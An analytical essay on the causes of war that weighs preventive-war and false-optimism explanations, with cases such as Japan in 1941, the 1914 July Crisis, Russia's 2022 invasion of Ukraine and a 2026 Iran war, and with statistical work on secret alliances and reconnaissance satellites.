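Going to war in haste, before a chance closes, may be especially wasteful because the other side might soon have conceded. The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 partly because Napoleon was keeping British forces busy. Britain did concede the main American demand, but a few weeks too late to prevent the war.

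The size of a window depends on how easy conquest is as well as on troop numbers. Suppose a country has half as many troops as its rival but will soon have twice as many. If an attacker can win with less than a two-to-one advantage, the rival has only a short time in which to act. If an attacker needs three to one, there is no window, because neither country could conquer the other before or after the change.

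### Japan's decision in 1941

The American economy was 4.3 times the size of Japan's in 1940, by the figures Debs uses. Japan nevertheless attacked the United States in December 1941, and the records of its leaders' meetings are full of arguments about time.

Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until 1940. According to Van Evera, Japanese planners thought they had a chance of victory as long as their navy was at least half the size of the American one. They expected it to fall from 70 percent of the American navy's size in late 1941 to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands and tied down Britain, which left all three countries' Asian colonies exposed. The United States had moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan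 also had less to fear from the north.

In July 1941 the United States imposed an oil embargo. Japan had enough oil for two years at most, and after that its navy could not have left port. In September the naval chief of staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, said Japan had a chance of winning "at the present time" but was getting weaker while the enemy was getting stronger. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Japan's leaders also believed that the United States would attack later if they waited.

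A deal would have had to stop Japan's decline. The United States could have resumed oil shipments, but it could also have cut them off again, and it was not going to scrap the warships it was building. Tojo warned that the Americans would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. In October, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye still thought a compromise was possible, but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange.

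Japanese officials hoped that American public opinion would turn against the war, perhaps because of Japanese victories in the south or the surrender of Britain. They did not plan to conquer the United States, and in a paper prepared for a conference with the emperor on 6 September, they wrote that it was "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender.

These documents fit the preventive explanation well. Japan's leaders were well informed about the decline they faced if they kept the peace, but they had hardly examined their prospects in a war. Van Evera finds that the senior policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win. In late October the army chief of staff said they could not spare four or five days for study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if they had to meet all night.

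### Hoping that the enemy would collapse or tire

Scholars have explained Japan's attack on the United States either by excessive optimism or by fear of decline. Debs thinks the second explanation is incomplete, because even a government that fears decline needs some idea of how a war could end well. In his account, the United States hoped to destroy Japan's ability to fight, and Japan hoped the United States would tire of the war.

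His model has two rounds. The stronger government makes an offer, and if the weaker one refuses, they fight. The first battle may decide the war. If it ends in stalemate, the stronger government makes another offer. The stronger government may open with a harsh offer because it hopes for a quick victory, and the weaker one may refuse in the hope of better terms after a stalemate.

Suppose that, even after a refusal, the stronger government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its enemy is fragile. A fragile enemy would collapse in the first battle 90 percent of the time and a sturdy one 50 percent of the time, so the stronger government gives itself an 82 percent chance of a quick victory. The weaker government knows that it is sturdy, so it has a 50 percent chance of surviving the first battle. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its enemy will give up if it survives, so it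 puts the chance of this outcome at 30 percent. The two outcomes cannot both happen, but the estimates add up to 112 percent.

Debs's best evidence that the Japanese hope was sincere comes from the end of the war. In late July 1945, after Japan had lost Okinawa, the Allies demanded that Japan surrender. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told businessmen that the demand showed the enemy also needed to end the war, and that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". The army minister still wanted to fight on after the second atomic bomb, because he thought heavy American losses in an invasion would lead to a compromise.

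His evidence for the American side is weaker. Roosevelt called for unconditional surrender in January 1943, more than a year after Pearl Harbor. Before the attack, some American officials had wanted to put off a war with Japan until their forces were stronger, rather than seize an early chance to crush a weak opponent. Delay makes sense for the rising side in a preventive war.

The Japanese officials' hope was also modest. They wrote only that they could not exclude a change in American opinion. That may still count as optimism in Debs's sense. If Washington was 95 percent sure of winning, Tokyo needed to put its own chance at only a little over 5 percent for the two estimates to total more than 100 percent. But exceeding 100 by a few points would not normally prevent a deal, because both sides would lose far more than that by fighting. The oil embargo and American shipbuilding gave Japan's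 leaders a reason to start the war, while the hope helped them imagine how it could end.

Japan's hope was also poorly founded. Van Evera's 2018 course notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, list Japan's attack as a case of both a closing window and false optimism about American will. The surprise attack that opened the war united the American public behind fighting it.

### Windows that nobody used

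Richard Ned Lebow raised the main objection in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), where he doubted that states go to war to exploit such windows. Many declines have led to no war. Randall Schweller finds in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war but that no democracy has ever started one. Van Evera counts Israel's attack in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive, and both contradict the claim about democracies unless it is limited to leading powers facing a challenger.

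In the early 1950s the United States had a large military advantage over the Soviet Union but did not use it to start a war. Its defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $44 billion in 1952, and officials who had spoken of American weakness soon spoke of great superiority, which they knew would not last. Drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Van Evera shows that American policy became tougher as the balance improved. In 1950 and 1951 the government planned only a mild response to an attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned for general war. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

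Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction. He explains it by how destructive such a war would have been and by the prospect that the United States would decline only to equality. After Stalin's death, some officials also thought that war with the Soviet Union could be avoided. The worked example is consistent with this, since with a smaller decline or a more destructive war there is a peace that both sides prefer to fighting. But to test a theory that can explain both war and peace in this way, someone has to measure the size and speed of the decline before knowing what happened.

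Nobody in this debate has tested the theory across history. Van Evera decided against it because measuring windows on that scale would take a massive effort. Instead, he followed Japan, Germany and the United States over several years and found that each became more aggressive as its window opened. That is a better comparison than his survey of optimism, which looked only at the period before war. But a 1980 study that he cites poses a problem for his theory. In it, A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler concluded that during a power shift, the rising state is more likely to start the war than the declining one.

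Leaders' warnings that time is running out deserve the same caution as their boasts of easy victory, because a leader who has already decided to fight has reason to say that waiting would be worse. Hitler used such warnings in 1939 to win over generals who did not want a war.

### Misjudging the window

Van Evera thinks windows are much more common in leaders' minds than in reality. He judges that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the countries that started them, and quotes Bismarck, who called preventive war "suicide for fear of death". The size and speed of a decline are hard to estimate, and an error in either can cause a war, though defeat alone does not prove that leaders made a mistake.

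When a state's chance of winning is about to fall, even a small overestimate of its current strength can cause war. With a stable balance of strength, a disagreement could prevent a deal only if it exceeded the combined cost of the war, which was 20 percentage points in the earlier examples. Suppose instead that A's true chance of winning is 0.55 today and 0.3 from the next period. Attacking now is worth 4.5 to A, slightly less than the 4.6 that B can offer, so A should accept. If A overrates its chance today by 5 percentage points, it values war at 5 and attacks.

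A can also go to war without being optimistic about the fighting. If its chance of winning will fall in two steps, B can offer it a peace worth 5.14, and waiting is better than war. If A wrongly believes that the whole decline will come at once, it expects at most 4.6 from peace, so it attacks. A estimates the war correctly but is too pessimistic about the future.

Japan's leaders in 1941 judged their own country's decline fairly accurately, but they made a larger error in assuming that Germany would win in Europe. Van Evera suggests that if they had waited until the spring of 1942, when a German victory looked more doubtful, they might never have attacked. Their hurry to act before the opportunity passed helped keep them from seeing how limited it was.

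A state is more likely to be wrong about its coming decline when a rival could be arming in secret. A rival that arms openly can expect to be attacked before it finishes, which gives it a reason not to start. Debs describes work with Nuno Monteiro in which war becomes hard to avoid when a state may be able to finish arming before its enemy finds out. The enemy must then act on suspicion, which may be wrong.

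In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to stop it from acquiring nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme. Van Evera lists this war, too, under both headings, because the American government overrated the danger of waiting and expected the war to be easier than it was.

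## What leaders expected in 1914, 2022 and 2026

Other wars besides the invasion of Iraq fit more than one explanation. A government may attack because it is sure of victory, because an enemy has hidden its strength, or because it expects to be weaker later. Historians can't tell which from the attack alone, so they need evidence of what leaders believed before they fought.

### Evidence for beliefs

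Kaiser Wilhelm II reportedly told German troops in August 1914 that they would be home before the leaves fell. This is weak evidence of what he expected, because a ruler might say it to departing soldiers whatever he believed. The British phrase "over by Christmas" is also weak evidence of what leaders expected. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) traces the phrase to the social pressure on men to enlist after the war had begun, when people used it to criticise those who had not yet joined up.

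People who wrote memoirs after the war had reputations to protect, and they helped spread the idea that popular enthusiasm had pushed politicians into it. This made no one in particular seem responsible for the decision. Historians have found much less enthusiasm among workers, women and people outside the cities. In the last days of July 1914, some 750,000 members and supporters of Germany's Social Democratic Party protested against war.

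Hindsight also makes a failed gamble look more foolish than a successful one. Many German generals thought the plan to attack France through the Ardennes in 1940 was reckless, but people now remember it as brilliant because it worked. A historian who knows that an invasion failed will notice the warnings that came true and overlook those that didn't.

Private estimates that officials wrote before the decision to go to war are better evidence of what leaders expected. So are spending choices, such as how much ammunition to store, because an official who expects a three-month war won't want to pay for three years of supplies. But a general who wants a bigger army has reason to predict a long and terrible war even in a secret memorandum. Planners may have planned for a quick victory because they expected one or because they dreaded a long war. If officials disagreed, the size of a stockpile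 reflects the views of whoever controlled the budget.

### How often the attacker wins

Some political scientists instead count how often the side that starts a war wins it. If governments start wars to win them, frequent failure suggests that they often misjudge their chances. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut applied this test to 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They generally treated the side that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator, and averaged the outcomes in two standard databases.

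| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Whole period | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation has come to dominate decisions for war, but other counts give different results. Wang and Ray studied just over a hundred wars involving great powers since 1495 and reported in 1994 that initiators won 56, 52, 53, 74 and 67 percent of them in successive centuries, doing better in the last two than in the first three. In *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), Lebow cites his own earlier data on wars involving rising and great powers since 1648, in which initiators won about half their wars and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter.

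The results depend partly on who counts as the initiator. One database lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it defines the initiator as the state that took the first militarised action. France declared war on Prussia in 1870 and lost, but Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, regards Prussia as the real initiator because Bismarck goaded France into declaring war. Under his coding, the initiator won. Lindley and Schildkraut tried several rules for identifying the initiator and got overall win rates for initiators from 46 to 62 percent, although the rate fell after 1900 under every rule.

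Lebow wrote in 2010 that about two thirds of initiators since 1945 had lost. In the table above, two thirds failed to win, but only 39 percent lost. A government that starts a war and draws has probably been disappointed, but it hasn't necessarily made the same mistake as one whose army collapsed.

A military defeat can serve the attacker's purpose. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 and lost on the battlefield, but the war's toll on Israel helped Egypt recover the Sinai Peninsula in a peace treaty. In Iraq, by contrast, the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 but then faced an insurgency. Lindley and Schildkraut reply, correctly, that leaders would normally rather win than lose, whatever their aims. But leaders may still knowingly accept poor odds, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

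A low win rate would not prove bad judgement, even if everyone agreed on the coding. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a government that correctly estimates an 80 percent chance that its rival is weak makes a low offer. In 100 such crises, 80 rivals are weak and accept the offer. The other 20 are strong and fight, and the government has a 30 percent chance of winning each war. On average it wins six wars and loses 14. Someone who looked only at the wars would think the government was deluded, though its estimates were accurate and its gamble was worth taking.

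The fall in attackers' win rate since 1900 is harder to attribute to bad luck, which, as Lindley and Schildkraut point out, should not have affected attackers more in one century than in another. Lebow argues that conquest has become more difficult because an invader once had only to defeat an army, but now often has to subdue a hostile population that receives weapons from abroad. Leaders who continued to attack without allowing for this would have been falsely optimistic. But the win rate could also have fallen because weak states now concede more often when an attacker would have won easily, so fewer of those disputes lead to war.

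Lebow also examines how leaders made their decisions, and finds miscalculation in nearly three quarters of the uses of armed force since 1945. In many cases he finds no evidence that the initiators had tried to assess the balance of power, and information that might have corrected them was often available. If he is right, many leaders never made the estimates that Blainey and Fearon think they disagreed about. However, his cases, like Van Evera's, are all uses of force, so his figure cannot show how much miscalculation raises the risk of war.

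### The July Crisis of 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, declared war on it a month later. Russia mobilised its army to support Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and its ally France. Britain joined the war when German troops invaded Belgium. Historians call the weeks between the assassination and the general war the July Crisis.

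By the 1980s most historians believed that Europe's leaders had expected a short war. Van Evera (1984) made a prominent case for this view in *The Cult of the Offensive*, arguing that exaggerated faith in attack led soldiers to expect rapid and decisive victories. The German war plan seemed to prove this. Alfred von Schlieffen, who wrote it in 1905 shortly before leaving his post as chief of the General Staff, wanted to destroy the French army around forty days after mobilisation and then send the troops east against Russia. The General Staff never worked out the eastern half of the plan.

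Later research found that leaders were much less confident in private. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, came to expect a long war even if the army carried out the plan. He wanted to build up long-term stocks, but he was blocked by the Prussian War Ministry, whose officials thought a modern economy was so fragile that whichever side lost the early battles would give up. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, also feared in July 1914 that a European war would bring down credit and industry, so even leaders who expected a short war could expect it to be very damaging.

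Moltke's plan for the Netherlands is stronger evidence than any memorandum that he was not confident of winning within weeks. Schlieffen had planned to march through the country, but Moltke left it neutral so that Germany could import goods through it during a British blockade. This confined his armies to a narrower route through Belgium and forced him to plan an immediate attack on the fortress of Liège. He would hardly have made the opening of the war harder for the sake of imports if he had expected a quick victory.

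The German navy also had reasons for doubt. In a 1913 war game, its fleet attacked the British in their own waters and was annihilated, but the navy never produced an alternative plan.

In *The New History of World War I* (2007), Lieber concluded that Germany's leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" because they wanted to dominate Europe, and that they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Morgan-Owen doubts that military or political leaders on any side agreed that the war would be short. He thinks historians should now explain why leaders chose war even though they knew what it might mean.

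Leaders can expect a long war without expecting to lose it. The German General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be so strong that Germany would have hardly any chance of winning, which implies that it still saw some chance in 1914. In December 1912, Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better".

Germany's political leaders also worried about their ally. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) describes a speech that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg gave to the heads of the south German governments in November 1912. He said Germany must support Austria-Hungary in a war over its position as a great power, or Germany might have to fight later "with a weakened Austria beside us". Moltke had virtually dictated the words. Bethmann Hollweg also said he wanted to avoid war for as long as honour allowed.

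Talk of a closing window was not new, however. Chiefs of the German General Staff had called for preventive war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and politicians had refused each time. Since the chiefs wanted war in such different circumstances, they may have had reasons other than a closing window. The historian Stig Förster, whom Morgan-Owen cites, argues that German officers owed their high social position to the belief that they could deliver victories. They would have risked that position by admitting that they no longer could.

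Austria-Hungary's leaders made a different mistake by trying to fight only Serbia. For much of July the German government also hoped to confine the war to the Balkans. Lebow finds similar errors in six of the nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. In those six, the initiators had wanted a limited war against a weaker state, but other powers came to its aid. Lebow selects only wars that spread, so he leaves out attackers who guessed correctly that nobody would intervene. Even so, expecting a local war in 1914 was a serious misjudgement about which countries would fight.

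Lebow also doubts that Austria-Hungary's leaders cared much about their chances of winning. He says that the emperor, Franz Josef, and especially the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, saw the assassination as a challenge to their honour and wanted war whatever the consequences. Conrad sent most of his troops against Serbia although the main threat came from Russia, which Lebow sees as further evidence that honour came first. But Conrad could also have done this because he hoped that Russia would stay out.

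On the other side, each government expected a great deal of its allies. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, attacked to tie down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, not to beat Germany in one battle. French and Russian planners overestimated the British navy, and some thought that cutting off Germany's overseas trade would end the war within four months. British observers had great hopes for the Russian army, which they called the "steam-roller". People's frequent tendency to overrate their own abilities does not explain why these planners overrated their allies.

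The British nevertheless prepared for a long war. In August 1914 the government began raising new armies that could not make a difference until well into 1915. The Admiralty ordered destroyers and submarines that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest. Britain made these decisions after entering the war, so they cannot show exactly what ministers expected when they chose to fight. But it made them before the trenches had stopped both armies, and with very little political opposition.

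In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS, Dominic Johnson cites Russia's three-pronged attack on Germany and Austria-Hungary as evidence of overconfidence. Morgan-Owen describes a less confident army, which had earlier planned to retreat and give up territory to gain time. Some officers doubted that an advance into East Prussia could work with so few railways. Russia attacked partly because Russian Poland was hard to defend, and partly because its ally France needed it to draw German troops away from the west, which may have required an ambitious plan.

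Debs likewise attributes Russia's decision to its resolve, despite its officials' doubts about winning. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, a step that would certainly lead to a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that they did so because Russia's decision helped French and German leaders justify their own plans to attack, although the celebrations look like mutual optimism. The German government in particular needed Russia to look like the aggressor to win over the Social Democrats, who had just been protesting against war. Its relief is therefore poor evidence that it expected to win easily.

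Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. If Germany expected its chances to worsen, that can explain its hurry, but Russia and France should then have wanted to wait. According to a notice from Snyder's institute at Columbia University (SIWPS, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*), he answers that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each power's calculations.

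Worries about allies could have this effect. Suppose Germany and France agree that each side has a 50 percent chance of winning a war in 1914 if all the allies take part. Germany fears that Austria-Hungary will stay out in the next crisis, which would cut Germany's chance to 30 percent. France fears the same about Russia. Both would then rather fight now, even though they agree about their present strength. But their chances of winning add up to 100 percent, so waiting cannot lower both. At least one of them must be too pessimistic about the future.

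Levy disputed Snyder's account in their exchange, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015). A government that did not think the moment favourable may also have entered the war simply because it thought abandoning an ally would be worse.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On the first day airborne troops landed at an airfield just outside Kyiv, and armoured columns drove towards the capital from the north. Russia used fewer than 200,000 troops against a country of about 40 million people, and spread them over several fronts. A government that expected determined resistance would have had little reason to spread so small a force so widely. Vladimir Putin did not call up reservists until September, though he may have delayed because he feared a call-up would be unpopular.

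It is harder to establish what Russian intelligence told Putin before the invasion, because most accounts come from leaks or foreign officials. Three days before the attack, Putin asked his security council on television whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin rebuked him. The exchange suggests that bringing Putin bad news would have been difficult, as McDermott expects under a personalist leader, though it does not reveal what Naryshkin had reported in private.

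The evidence about Ukrainian expectations is also poor. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that foreign warnings of an imminent invasion were causing panic. He later explained that telling Ukrainians to prepare for war would have damaged the economy and driven people abroad. His public calm may therefore have hidden serious concern, though this explanation also defends him against the charge of being unprepared. Once the invasion began, he spoke of "the strength of the Ukrainian people", but a president under attack would probably say that even if he expected to lose. Ukrainians may have fought because they found Russian rule intolerable, without being confident of victory.

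Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and two years later the war was a stalemate. In an RSIS commentary, Johnson treats the invasion as a clear case of overconfidence. Russia overrated its army and its control over events, and underrated Ukraine's resolve, Western sanctions and the help that NATO countries would send. Johnson thinks a second bias contributed. People give more weight to bad news than to good, so governments exaggerate the threats they face. On this account, Putin overestimated both the danger from outside and his ability to remove it by force.

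Debs points out that most analysts also expected Russia to win quickly. Russia scored about five times as high as Ukraine on the Correlates of War index, which combines population, urban population, industry, energy use, military spending and troop numbers. Western analysts did not share Putin's pride in the Russian army or depend on him for their jobs, so if they made the same forecast, the error may have been reasonable.

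Putin and his Western opponents' agreement that the Russian army was strong is less reassuring if Johnson is right. His theory predicts that governments will overrate their own strength and that outsiders will exaggerate the threat those governments pose, so the two sides could have overrated the army for opposite reasons. They also relied on much of the same visible evidence, such as the number of tanks, and had no easy way to measure how hard Ukrainians would fight.

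Lindley and Schildkraut found 38 wars in which the initiator was at least three times as strong as its target, and the initiator won 62 percent of them. Initiators with a smaller advantage, or none, won about half their wars. The index used to measure strength is crude, and a five-to-one advantage may bring better odds than three to one. Even so, a forecaster who knew only these figures would have favoured Russia without treating a Russian victory as nearly certain.

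Russia's plan is also harder to defend than its forecast. An analyst who wrongly expected Kyiv to fall could revise the forecast, but Putin committed an army to a plan that depended on Ukraine collapsing, with little provision in case it didn't. Expecting to win was a reasonable error, but the plan suggests that Putin was far too sure of winning, and that overconfidence would be a misperception under Levy's test.

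### The war on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The three governments' private estimates of how the war would go will probably stay secret for years, and their public statements are no more reliable than the Kaiser's. It is therefore too early to say with confidence whether any of the three was falsely optimistic.

The same countries had fought eight months earlier. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites. In Blainey's theory, enemies learn their relative strength by fighting, so a second war this soon needs an explanation. The first war may have left important questions unanswered, such as how much punishment Iran's government could survive. Or the governments may have understood each other's strength fairly well but been unable to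 trust any promise about what Iran would rebuild or whether its enemies would attack again.

Estimates from before February 2026 could help decide between these accounts. If American and Israeli planners expected Iran to give in within days while Iranian planners expected to outlast them, the war would look like the result of a disagreement about strength. If both sides expected much the same war and the attackers mainly worried about how strong Iran would be in a few years, it would look preventive. Each side's stocks of interceptors and bombs would also give some idea of how long a war it had prepared for.

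### Which explanation fits each war

Germany's decision in 1914 is best explained by fear that its chances in a war would worsen with time. Moltke expected a hard war and thought a later one would be worse, and he accepted the drawbacks of precautions that an optimist would have had no reason to take. False optimism still played a part, mainly in the hope that Austria-Hungary could fight Serbia alone and in what the powers expected of their allies. It is a poor explanation for Russia's decision if Debs is right that Russian officials had doubts. The popular account, in which every government expected an easy victory, is the least convincing.

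False optimism fits the Russian invasion of 2022 much better. Russia may also have feared that Ukraine would become stronger and move closer to the West. That preventive motive could explain why Putin wanted a war, but not why he sent so few troops or expected so little resistance. Hidden information probably contributed to his optimism, since foreign analysts also underestimated how well Ukraine would fight. There is less evidence that both sides were optimistic, because Ukraine's leaders had reason to resist even if they thought they would probably lose.

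It is too early to say which explanation best fits the Iran war of 2026. The fighting in 2025 makes it less likely that the two sides were simply ignorant of each other's military strength, which slightly favors the preventive explanation.

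## Whether hidden strength makes war more likely

If disagreement about relative strength causes war, governments that hide their strength should fight more often, and governments that can watch each other's forces should fight less. Political scientists can test both predictions on many pairs of countries without working out what any leader privately believed.

### Why a strong government hides its strength

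A strong government could win concessions by revealing its military capabilities but, as Fearon noted, its rival could then prepare for them. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that both strong and weak governments hide their capabilities for military reasons like this. He notes that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and convincing ways to prove what their forces can do, so difficulty proving strength is not always what stops governments from revealing it.

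In the autumn of 1950, China had to choose between deterring the United States and surprising it. United Nations forces, most of them American and South Korean, had routed the North Korean army. At the end of September the American government had to decide whether to send troops across the 38th parallel, the old border, and unify Korea by force. The main uncertainty was whether China would intervene.

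American officials saw little sign that China would intervene in Korea. Slantchev (2010) recounts in *Feigning Weakness* that China had not moved large forces across the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had issued threats in state newspapers and sent somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it indicated that South Korean troops could cross the parallel if the Americans stayed behind it.

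In late November the American command still thought that more than 440,000 UN troops faced at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". On 24 November General MacArthur began an offensive that he expected to bring his soldiers home by Christmas. China had more than 300,000 men in North Korea, and their counter-attack shattered the offensive. They had stayed hidden by marching over mountain roads and spending the days under camouflage, and their officers were allowed to shoot anyone who moved while aircraft were overhead.

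The economist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain, because the UN command might have been content to stop around Pyongyang if a large Chinese army had entered openly and early. Slantchev answers that entering openly would have made any war that followed much worse for China. American aircraft could have destroyed the Chinese troops before they reached the front, and the United States could have sent more forces.

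His explanation assumes that China would rather have kept the Americans away from its border without a war. If Mao Zedong had already decided to fight, hiding the army was just good tactics. The Americans also had some warning. Chinese troops had attacked UN forces in late October and early November before breaking off, so by 24 November MacArthur had more reason for caution than officials in Washington had had in September.

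### How feigning weakness can pay

In Slantchev's model, a government in China's position chooses between a bold demand that reveals its strength and a modest one that hides it. Suppose government A is either strong or weak, and only A knows which. A demands a share of a territory it disputes with government B. If B refuses, it can mobilise more troops before the two fight. B loses 15% of the territory's value if it mobilises, and each side loses another 5% in the war.

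| A's chance of winning | B does not mobilise | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| A is strong | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A is weak | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Mobilising is worth its cost to B only against a strong opponent, so B does it only if it thinks A is more likely to be strong than weak. With these numbers, the model has a stable outcome in which a strong A alternates unpredictably between two demands:

| Strong A's demand | Chance that B refuses | Does B mobilise? | Value of the war to A | A's average payoff |
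|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | Yes | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 40% | No | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A weak A would not risk demanding 0.9, so that demand convinces B that A is strong. A weak A would demand 0.6, so a strong A that demands the same amount could pass for weak. The strong A gives up some of the territory it could have demanded, but if war comes, it meets an unprepared enemy. If B initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A is strong, a strong A feigns weakness two-thirds of the time.

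The deception creates mutual optimism in the strict sense. When B refuses the modest demand, it believes it has a 45 percent chance of winning, while a strong A knows its own chance is 90 percent. After the costs of war, B expects 0.40 and A expects 0.85, for a total of 1.25, but the prize is worth only 1.

In this model, feints are rarer when surprise gives a bigger advantage. B knows how badly an unexpected attack could hurt it, so it mobilises on weaker evidence, and A has less to gain from a modest demand. Feints are more common when mobilising is expensive, because B then needs stronger evidence before it pays for extra troops. Either way, B cannot conclude that A is weak just because A has not shown its strength.

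### What secret alliances show

A statistical test needs a kind of strength that one government knew about, its rival did not, and researchers can see today. Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, used secret alliances. A government that signs a secret treaty knows it may have an ally's army on its side. Its rival knows about the ally's army but doesn't know which side that army would join. Historians have since found many of these treaties in the archives, and a database of alliances since 1815 records which provisions were secret.

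Bas and Schub measured each country's strength with the Correlates of War index. They added the scores of a country's allies to its own, leaving out any ally it shared with its rival. They then calculated what each government would have thought its chances of winning were, given that it knew its own secret allies but could only estimate its rival's.

Suppose countries A, B and C each have a strength of 10, and C is secretly allied with A. A expects to fight with 20 against 10 and puts its chance of winning at 67 percent. B doesn't know about the alliance, so it expects to fight with 10 against 10 and puts its chance at 50 percent. The two estimates add up to 117 percent. The total can also fall below 100 percent. If neither A nor B has a secret ally but each allows for the other having hidden help worth 2, each puts its chance at about 45 percent.

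The study compared how often pairs of countries entered a new militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. With the two countries' relative power, distance, political systems and any existing alliance held constant, mutual optimism raised the chance of a dispute from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. When Bas and Schub used the total of the two estimates instead of a yes-or-no measure of mutual optimism, a rise in that total from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the chance from 2.6 to 3.1 percent.

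The increase from 2.7 to 4.3 percent is large in relative terms, at about 60 percent more disputes. The increase from 2.6 to 3.1 percent is only about a fifth, although it reflects a very large change in beliefs. In the bargaining model, a change from 0.8 to 1.3 would often eliminate every possible deal. One reason for the modest effect may be that most pairs of countries, like Blainey's Prussia and Afghanistan, have nothing to fight about. Another is that the index is only a rough guide to who would win, and an ally that has signed a treaty may not join the fighting.

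The main threat to the result is that governments may sign secret alliances because they expect a conflict. In April 1866 Italy secretly promised to join Prussia in a war against Austria, provided Prussia started it within three months, and the war began in June. Austria might have been more cautious if it had known exactly what Italy had promised, but Prussia sought the treaty because it was already considering war. Controls for power and distance do not remove this problem.

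Errors in the data probably make the effect of secrecy look smaller than it was. Some secret treaties have never come to light, so the study wrongly counts those countries as having no hidden help. Spies discovered others at the time, so the rival already knew about them. The study is also limited because most militarised disputes never become wars. It shows that hidden allies are associated with more confrontations, but provides much less evidence about how often they lead to large-scale fighting.

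Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia resisted in the hope of Russian support. The two governments had different expectations about whether Germany would get involved. Germany and Austria-Hungary had published their main alliance treaty in 1888, so the uncertainty was largely about how far Germany would go beyond the treaty's defensive terms. Germany made this clear in March 1909, when it demanded that Russia accept the annexation. Russia gave way, and Serbia soon backed down without a war, as the theory would predict.

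### What satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites make some kinds of strength much harder to hide. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), they gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the shortage of intelligence that had marked the early Cold War. In 1961, American satellite photographs helped dispel the belief in a missile gap favoring the Soviet Union.

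Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, examined which pairs of states had militarised disputes with many casualties between 1950 and 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, especially if both did. Writing for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke report that the protection for satellite owners holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

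This outcome is closer to war than the one in the alliance study. But countries did not receive satellites at random. For most of the period, the few states that had them were rich and powerful, and nearly all had nuclear weapons, which give a rival a strong reason to avoid a major clash even without satellites. Because mostly the same few countries had both, statistical controls have trouble separating the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons.

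Early and Gartzke also explain their result mainly by the difficulty of surprise attack. A government that knows its rival can see its tanks assembling may call off an attack even if the two always agreed about who would win a long war. Satellites may also avert preventive wars. Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that his model with Debs always ends in peace if rivals can see perfectly whether a state is arming. The satellite study is therefore good evidence that openness is associated with peace, but weaker evidence that openness works by correcting optimism.

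Unlike human spies, satellites keep working after the target knows about them. A government that learns from a spy about a gap in an enemy's defences cannot reveal this in negotiations, because the enemy would close the gap, so it may be tempted to attack through the gap instead. If both sides know that satellites can detect the gap, the stronger side can ask for concessions openly.

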